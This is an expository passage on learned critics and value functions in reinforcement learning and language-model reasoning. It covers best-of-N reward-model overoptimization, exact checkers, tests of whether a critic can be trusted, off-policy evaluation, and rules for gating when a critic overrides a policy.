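*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) used such repeated attempts to check a learned critic. When PPO trains a language model, a value network estimates the probability of a correct answer from each point in a solution. On maths problems, this network was barely better than random choice at ranking alternative next steps. Replacing its estimates with averages over repeated attempts gave better results in less training time, despite the computation needed for the extra attempts.

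Learned values for reasoning can work much better with more suitable training. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains the value network on the results of attempts by the initial policy before it starts to update the policy. With this and several other changes to PPO, the model scored 60 per cent on AIME 2024, a maths competition. Without the initial value training, it scored 11 per cent. This fits with Dong and colleagues' result because PPO needs the values of its current policy, which the initial training provides, whereas their robot's critic had to learn the values of a better policy.

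A separate critic can also guide the search for an answer. In *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a value model with 1.5 billion parameters on 2.5 million reasoning attempts. The language model writes several continuations, and the search proceeds from those the value model scores highest. A vote among the finished solutions, weighted by their values, then decides the answer. With a budget of 64 solutions, a small language model averaged about 46 per cent on four maths competitions, and the search outperformed both best-of-N and an unweighted vote. The competition problems were new but of the same kind as those in the training data.

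Digi-Q trains an action-value function for agents that operate phones. It first trains a vision-language model to predict whether an action will noticeably change the screen, then learns the values from the model's internal features. The first stage makes these features depend on the action, which addresses the problem Dong and colleagues found in critics that ignore the action. On tasks from a standard Android benchmark, Digi-Q improved on the best earlier method by 21 per cent. Its policy learns from the critic during training, so this result does not show how well the critic would choose actions in an unfamiliar app.

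### When more samples make answers worse

Language models provide some of the clearest measurements of how performance changes as an agent chooses among more candidates. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict whether a solution to a school maths problem was correct. When they picked the highest-scoring of N solutions (best-of-N), accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions per problem and then fell. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the model scores highly.

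Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect more systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller models to imitate its judgements. They then selected answers with a small model and scored them with the large one. For best-of-N, the improvement in the true score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and α and β depend on the small model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. As an illustration, take α = 1 and β = 0.25, with the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N.

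| Samples | Improvement in the true score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

The decline is slow because the distance d grows slowly with N. The eggplant robot's performance fell much sooner, after 10 candidates with one critic and 50 with the other. A robot selects an action at every step, so its critic's errors can lead to bad choices many times in one run, whereas these language models made only one selection per question.

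### Exact checkers

A computer can sometimes check an answer without a learned score. A proof checker tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic, and a test suite runs a program and compares its output with the correct result. Neither is trained on data, so both work equally well on familiar and unfamiliar answers.

Suppose a language model solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts. With an exact checker, its chance of finding a correct solution is 63 per cent after 100 attempts and almost 100 per cent after 1,000. If a learned scorer instead accepts every correct solution but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones, about half of the accepted solutions are wrong, however many attempts the model makes.

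Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast in *Large Language Monkeys*. On a benchmark of real software faults, where test suites checked the repairs, one model solved 16 per cent of the problems with a single attempt and 56 per cent with 250. On maths problems without an automatic checker, other models also produced correct answers to more problems with more attempts. But choosing an answer by reward model or majority vote stopped improving results after a few hundred attempts, because these methods often failed to pick the correct one.

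Exact checkers can also accept wrong answers. A program can pass every test and still fail on an input that the tests omit, and a valid formal proof may prove a slightly different statement from the one intended. Most checkers also need a finished answer, so they can't directly show which partial solution a model should continue. The model can instead complete each partial solution many times and check the results, but using a learned critic is much faster.

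### Training on the problem at hand

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, train a language model on the problem it is trying to solve. A state is a complete candidate solution, such as a program, and an action is the reasoning and code that produce the next candidate. The method uses no learned critic, and the reward is a measured score, for example 1 divided by the program's running time, or 0 if the solution is invalid.

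The TTT-Discover method makes 512 attempts at a time, updates the model and repeats this 50 times, which costs about $500 per problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning aims for a high average reward, but here one excellent solution is enough. The training therefore weights each attempt in proportion to exp(βR), where R is its reward. If one program scores 1.00 and another 1.05, ordinary training treats them almost equally, while with β = 50 the better one gets 12 times the weight. In practice, the method adjusts β during training.

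The model also builds on its earlier solutions. To choose which one to improve, it uses a formula much like the one in MuZero's tree search, but with the best measured score that a solution has led to instead of an average of learned values.

| Problem | Best human result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem, upper bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| Program for an A100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 4,531 | 2,198 |
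| Program for an H100 chip, microseconds (lower is better) | 1,371 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest, points (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data, score (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

TTT-Discover also beat the earlier AI record for the overlap problem, which was 0.380924. The model had not seen solutions this good in training, but it could measure each new one and learn from the result. Yuksekgonul and colleagues limit the method to problems with continuous scores, where a slightly better attempt earns a slightly higher reward. If every attempt at a proof fails, the checker gives them all zero, so the scores don't show which came closest.

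## Tests of whether a learned value function can be trusted

KataGo's value estimates are accurate in most positions but badly wrong for certain rings of stones, and they look equally confident in both cases. An agent that could detect such errors in advance could use its critic where the values are reliable and follow its trained policy elsewhere. Researchers have several tests for detecting these errors, but each misses some.

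### Consistency with the next estimate

The easiest test to run is to measure the *Bellman error*, which needs only recorded transitions. It is the difference between the critic's estimate for a state and action and the average of the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next step. Exact values have a Bellman error of zero everywhere, but a small Bellman error does not necessarily mean that a critic is accurate.

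Fujimoto and colleagues showed that it often doesn't. If Δ is the critic's true error, then

Bellman error = Δ(s, a) − γ · (average of Δ(s′, a′))

Value errors in the same direction at successive steps largely cancel in the Bellman error. With γ = 0.99, a critic whose values are all 100 too high has a Bellman error of only 1, about the same as the average for a critic whose errors are +1 or −1 at random. An average Bellman error of 1 can therefore accompany an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

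Adding 100 to every estimate wouldn't change the robot's choices, but gaps in the data can hide errors that would. Suppose the exit from the robot's corridor gives a reward of 0.6, γ is 0.9, and the data don't include the final step from cell 3 to the dock. If the critic estimates that this step is worth 0.5 instead of 1, it values a step right at 0.45 in cell 2 and 0.405 in cell 1. Every recorded transition then has a Bellman error of zero, but in cell 1 the robot takes the exit for 0.6 even though walking to the dock is worth 0.81.

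Fujimoto and colleagues also compared two ways to learn the values of a fixed expert policy. One minimises the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE), moves each estimate towards a target that it holds fixed during the update. The table shows the mean squared Bellman error and the value error, as a fraction of the average true value, for a simulated humanoid.

| Noise added to the expert's actions in the data | Direct method, Bellman error | Direct method, value error | FQE, Bellman error | FQE, value error |
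|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 633.68 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.63 | 483.69 | 0.10 |

In every row, the critic with the much smaller Bellman error had the larger value error. Bellman error was more useful for comparing critics trained by the same method on data from the policy itself, where the two errors were strongly correlated.

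### Disagreement among critics

Engineers can train several critics from different starting weights and treat a wide spread in their estimates as a sign that the estimates may be unreliable. This multiplies the compute needed for training but doesn't require knowing the true values. The test detects errors only when the critics extrapolate differently from sparse data, so it misses errors they all share.

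*Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) demonstrates this failure with three networks that predict what happens when a simulated arm pushes a block. Engineers use disagreement among such models in the same way as disagreement among critics. Under the training conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and the error in the block's predicted position was 0.56 one step ahead and 0.22 at 15 steps ahead.

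Khan and Šiljak then changed the environment during a run. A slippery floor multiplied the prediction error by 2.79 but reduced disagreement by 23 per cent. An alarm set to go off in 5 per cent of normal runs went off in only 2 per cent of runs on the slippery floor. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the block's motion, raised disagreement more than any of the physical changes did.

The networks used the block's position but made almost no use of its motion. In training, the block had moved only while the arm was pushing it, so its earlier motion added little information. When all the networks leave out the same information, that omission doesn't make their predictions differ, and Khan and Šiljak expect that a more varied ensemble wouldn't help. Their ensemble was small and lightly trained, and they tested only one task. Comparing each prediction with the next camera image did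 reveal the slippery floor, but only after the robot had acted.

Critics can also share errors, which weakens the uncertainty-weighted update of Oren and colleagues. Collecting more samples may make decisions worse. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) tested a rule that acts when an estimate is large compared with its standard error. With more samples, the share of harmful decisions rose from 31.5 to 44.1 per cent, because the standard error shrank but the average remained biased.

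### Distance from the training data

An agent can also measure how far its current state and action are from the nearest recorded ones, or estimate how densely the data cover that region. This requires access to the data and a suitable measure of distance.

An experiment in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering* (Singh, 2026) shows when such a test would work. An agent on a two-dimensional plane chooses a move towards a goal, and the value of the move is the negative of the distance remaining afterwards. The data contain only moves shorter than 0.4, and the best move is always among them. The table compares a critic trained by temporal-difference learning with two trained by contrastive learning, one of which has bounded scores. Each critic chose from 256 candidate moves, most of them longer than 0.4.

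| How the agent chose | Average loss compared with the best candidate | Choices outside the data, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference critic | 0.08 | 1 |
| At random | 0.57 | 71 |
| Contrastive critic, bounded scores | 0.64 | 60 |
| Contrastive critic, unbounded scores | 0.98 | 94 |

A distance test would have rejected nearly all of the worst critic's choices. But Singh also tested the critics in a maze, with candidates drawn from a policy that imitated the data. These candidates lay within the range of the data, and the contrastive critics still ranked them badly.

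A state's distance from the data can also be misleading. A slippery floor looks the same as a normal one, and in Kang and colleagues' mazes, two places on either side of a wall have similar coordinates but very different values. The opposite mistake is likely in a new building, where every camera image may be far from the data. An agent that rejected them all would lose any benefit from a critic that generalises well.

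### Predicted and actual returns

If an agent can make trial runs, an engineer can compare the critic's predictions with the returns. A common summary is the *explained variance*, which *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) defines as

1 − Var(return − predicted value) / Var(return)

The critic scores 0 if it does no better than always predicting the average return, and 1 if its predictions match the returns apart from any constant error. The test requires runs of the right policy in the kind of state the engineer cares about, so runs in the old building reveal little about the critic's accuracy in the new one.

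A critic can also score highly yet be useless for choosing actions. Suppose a robot works in three rooms, with these chances of success in per cent.

| Room | Left, true | Right, true | Left, critic | Right, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 10 | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average | 50 | 54 | 54 | 50 |
| Easy | 90 | 94 | 94 | 90 |

The critic's estimates have a correlation of 0.99 with the true values and explain 98.5 per cent of their variance. If the policy chooses left and right equally often, the critic's average for each room is exactly right. But the greedy action is wrong in every room. The differences between rooms are so much larger than those between actions that they almost entirely determine the correlation and the variance explained.

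A trained critic can predict returns well and still rank actions little better than chance. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) trained PPO agents to trade in a simulated market whose optimal strategy is known. The critics explained 93 per cent of the variance in returns on average. In each of 120 test states, the study then simulated the results of two different trading rates and checked whether the critic assigned the higher value to the better one. It did so 51.7 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. One likely reason is that each decision covers only 1/5,000 of the trading period, so the difference in value between actions is small.

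In language models too, a value function can fit its data well and still rank actions poorly. The value network in *VinePPO* explained 70 to 90 per cent of the variance but barely beat random choice at ranking next steps. Similarly, the planning critics of Müller and colleagues fitted their data well but rated many actions alike.

### Ranking actions in the same state

A more direct test holds the state fixed, tries several actions and compares the results with the critic's ranking. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. They ran each candidate action three times from the same state and used the critic to rate the state that followed.

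| Pairs of actions | Ranked correctly, per cent |
|---|---|
| All 195 pairs | 57 |
| Half with the smaller gaps between the critic's estimates | 53 |
| Quarter with the largest gaps | 71 |

The critic was useful despite this weak ranking. An agent that drew four actions and chose by majority vote succeeded in 56.9 per cent of games, while one that chose the action leading to the highest-valued state succeeded in 70.4 per cent. Many of the critic's mistakes were probably between actions of nearly equal value, where a wrong choice barely lowers the chance of success. Some apparent mistakes may also have been correct choices, because three runs per action give only a noisy estimate of its value. In the 12 pairs where one action succeeded every time and the other never did, the critic was right 11 times.

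It therefore helps to measure how much value the wrong choices lose as well as how often they occur. Singh measured both in the maze. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It also gives a loss, which is 0 for the best of 64 candidates and 1 for an average candidate.

| Critic | Rank correlation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal-difference | 0.90 | 0.04 |
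| Contrastive, unbounded scores | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Contrastive, bounded scores | 0.23 | 1.15 |

The contrastive critics had done almost perfectly on their usual test, distinguishing a goal the agent later reached from an unrelated one. But choosing by the bounded scores was worse than choosing at random.

Singh didn't know the true values in the maze, so he used three other learned value functions as the reference. They came from the same family of methods as the temporal-difference critic, which probably makes that critic look more accurate than it is. In two harder mazes, the references disagreed too much to be usable. Singh also ran the chosen actions in the simulator, following the same policy afterwards. The returns of the temporal-difference critic and the unbounded contrastive critic did not differ detectably, since a single action often has little effect on a whole run.

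Testing two actions by running each repeatedly from the same state takes many runs when their success rates are close. An engineer needs about 1,250 runs of each action to distinguish success rates of 50 and 54 per cent at roughly two standard errors. A simulator can return to the same state that often, but a real robot usually can't.

The choice of comparison also matters. *RankQ* (2026) compared successful robot actions with altered versions. Conservative critics ranked successful actions above random ones about as well as RankQ's own critic did, but were less accurate when the alterations were small. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a critic to decide how many planned actions to carry out before replanning. It compared the critic with rules that always rank the longer or the shorter sequence higher, to check whether the critic had learned more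 than a fixed preference for longer or shorter sequences.

A score that fails a test across states can still be suitable for choosing actions within a state. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) derives a score from expert demonstrations. In theory, this score ranks the actions in each state exactly but includes an unknown constant for each state. An agent could therefore use it to choose its next action, but not to compare the states that two plans lead to.

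### Evaluation from logged data

In medicine and other fields where testing a new policy directly is too dangerous, engineers have to judge it from data that another policy collected, which is called *off-policy evaluation*. One method, fitted Q evaluation (FQE), trains a critic for the new policy on the logged transitions and uses the critic's values for the starting states as the predicted return.

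The accuracy of fitted Q evaluation (FQE) depends on how well the data cover the relevant transitions. In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments with a simulated half-cheetah, FQE's value error was 3 per cent of the average value when the data came from the expert's own runs. The error rose to 13 per cent with noise of 0.1 and 25 per cent with noise of 0.5. FQE can fill gaps by generalising, but if relevant transitions are missing, no measure calculated from the data can rule out a large error.

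Another method gives more weight to logged runs whose actions the new policy would be more likely to take. It avoids fitting a critic but needs overlap between the new policy and the old one that produced the logs. If the old policy takes the new policy's preferred action half the time, only about one run in a million matches those preferred actions for 20 steps.

An engineer also shouldn't evaluate choices with the critic that made them, because selection favours actions the critic overrates. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) uses one critic to choose among treatments proposed by a language model, and separate models to evaluate the results. The critic has two sets of value estimates, and the gap between them helps rank the candidate treatments. The paper warns that this gap is neither a calibrated measure of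 uncertainty nor a probability that a treatment is safe.

### Rules for overriding the policy

An agent can use these tests to decide when its critic should override its policy. *SPAARS* (2026) uses its critics to choose in each state between a restricted controller and one with direct control of the robot. If the critics disagree about the direct controller's action, the robot returns to the restricted one. *HypEMBER* (2026) favours actions with high values and little disagreement between critics. Neither rule protects against an error that all the critics share.

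*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) uses a fallback policy unless the critic's value for the current state has risen by a set amount above a stored value. It makes occasional random exceptions because the critic may be wrong. An overestimate in an unfamiliar state could produce the required rise as easily as real progress would.

A simpler precaution is to limit how much the critic can change the action. In three robot tasks, *Guided Action Flow* (2026) changed actions by only 3 to 5 per cent of the typical distance between two samples from the policy. Small changes limit the critic's potential benefit as well as its potential harm.

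Other rules test the policy instead of the critic. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) trains a second policy to correct the first, and early in training applies the corrections only where the first is uncertain. It measures uncertainty by distance from the data or by disagreement among several policies. These rules can conflict with those that test the critic, because in an unfamiliar state the policy may be uncertain, which is a reason to use the critic, while the critics disagree, which is a reason to avoid it. When both are uncertain, neither is a safe default, and the robot may do better to slow down or ask for help.

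### Gating compared with constant improvement

*VLA-ATTC* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few experiments that compare such gating with a method that tries to improve every action. The robot draws two action sequences from its policy and carries one out if they are similar. Otherwise it draws more candidates, and a learned model compares them in pairs until one remains. The table gives average success rates in per cent on ten simulated tasks.

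| Policy | Policy alone | Selection only when samples differ | Selection at every decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 82.8 | 90.6 | 92.2 |
| π0.5 | 90.6 | 94.0 | 95.4 |

The gate kept most of the gain with less computation, but it did not prevent failures. Selecting at every decision was at least as good as using the gate on all ten tasks with both policies. The gate measures the policy's uncertainty, so it isn't designed to detect errors in the model that makes the comparisons.

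*How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) found that selecting among candidate actions helped most when a gate allowed it at about half of the decisions, with a gain of 0.026 over the policy's own action. Where the policy's action always succeeded, replacing it lowered the success rate by 7.6 percentage points. A gate based on the robot model's internal representation of the scene worked well, but one based only on the model's value estimate gained just 0.007.

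In a larger test, 127 paired runs succeeded only with selection and 59 only without it. When the robot started in altered positions, success rose from 65.1 to 75.8 per cent with selection. When the object layouts were altered, a condition in which the policy already did well, success was 87.4 per cent with selection and 88.6 per cent without it.

*Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) gives similar evidence from web agents in which a language model proposes several actions and a second step chooses among them. The agents completed 35.0 per cent of tasks in which the second step overruled a strong majority of the proposals at least once, and 46.9 per cent of the rest. Harder tasks may involve more overrides, so this doesn't prove that the overrides caused the failures. The second step did help when the proposals were split.

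Gates can also control how much a policy learns from its critic during training. *EVPO* (2026) uses the critic only while the critic's explained variance is above zero, and otherwise compares each return with the batch average. Higher and lower thresholds both gave worse results. Gao and colleagues use a more specific test, in which the agent tries alternative actions at random points in training and records whether each run succeeds. It then gives the critic's comparisons more weight if earlier ones with a similar gap in value were correct. With this and other changes to PPO, success in ALFWorld rose from 63.5 to 87.5 per cent, though that result doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.
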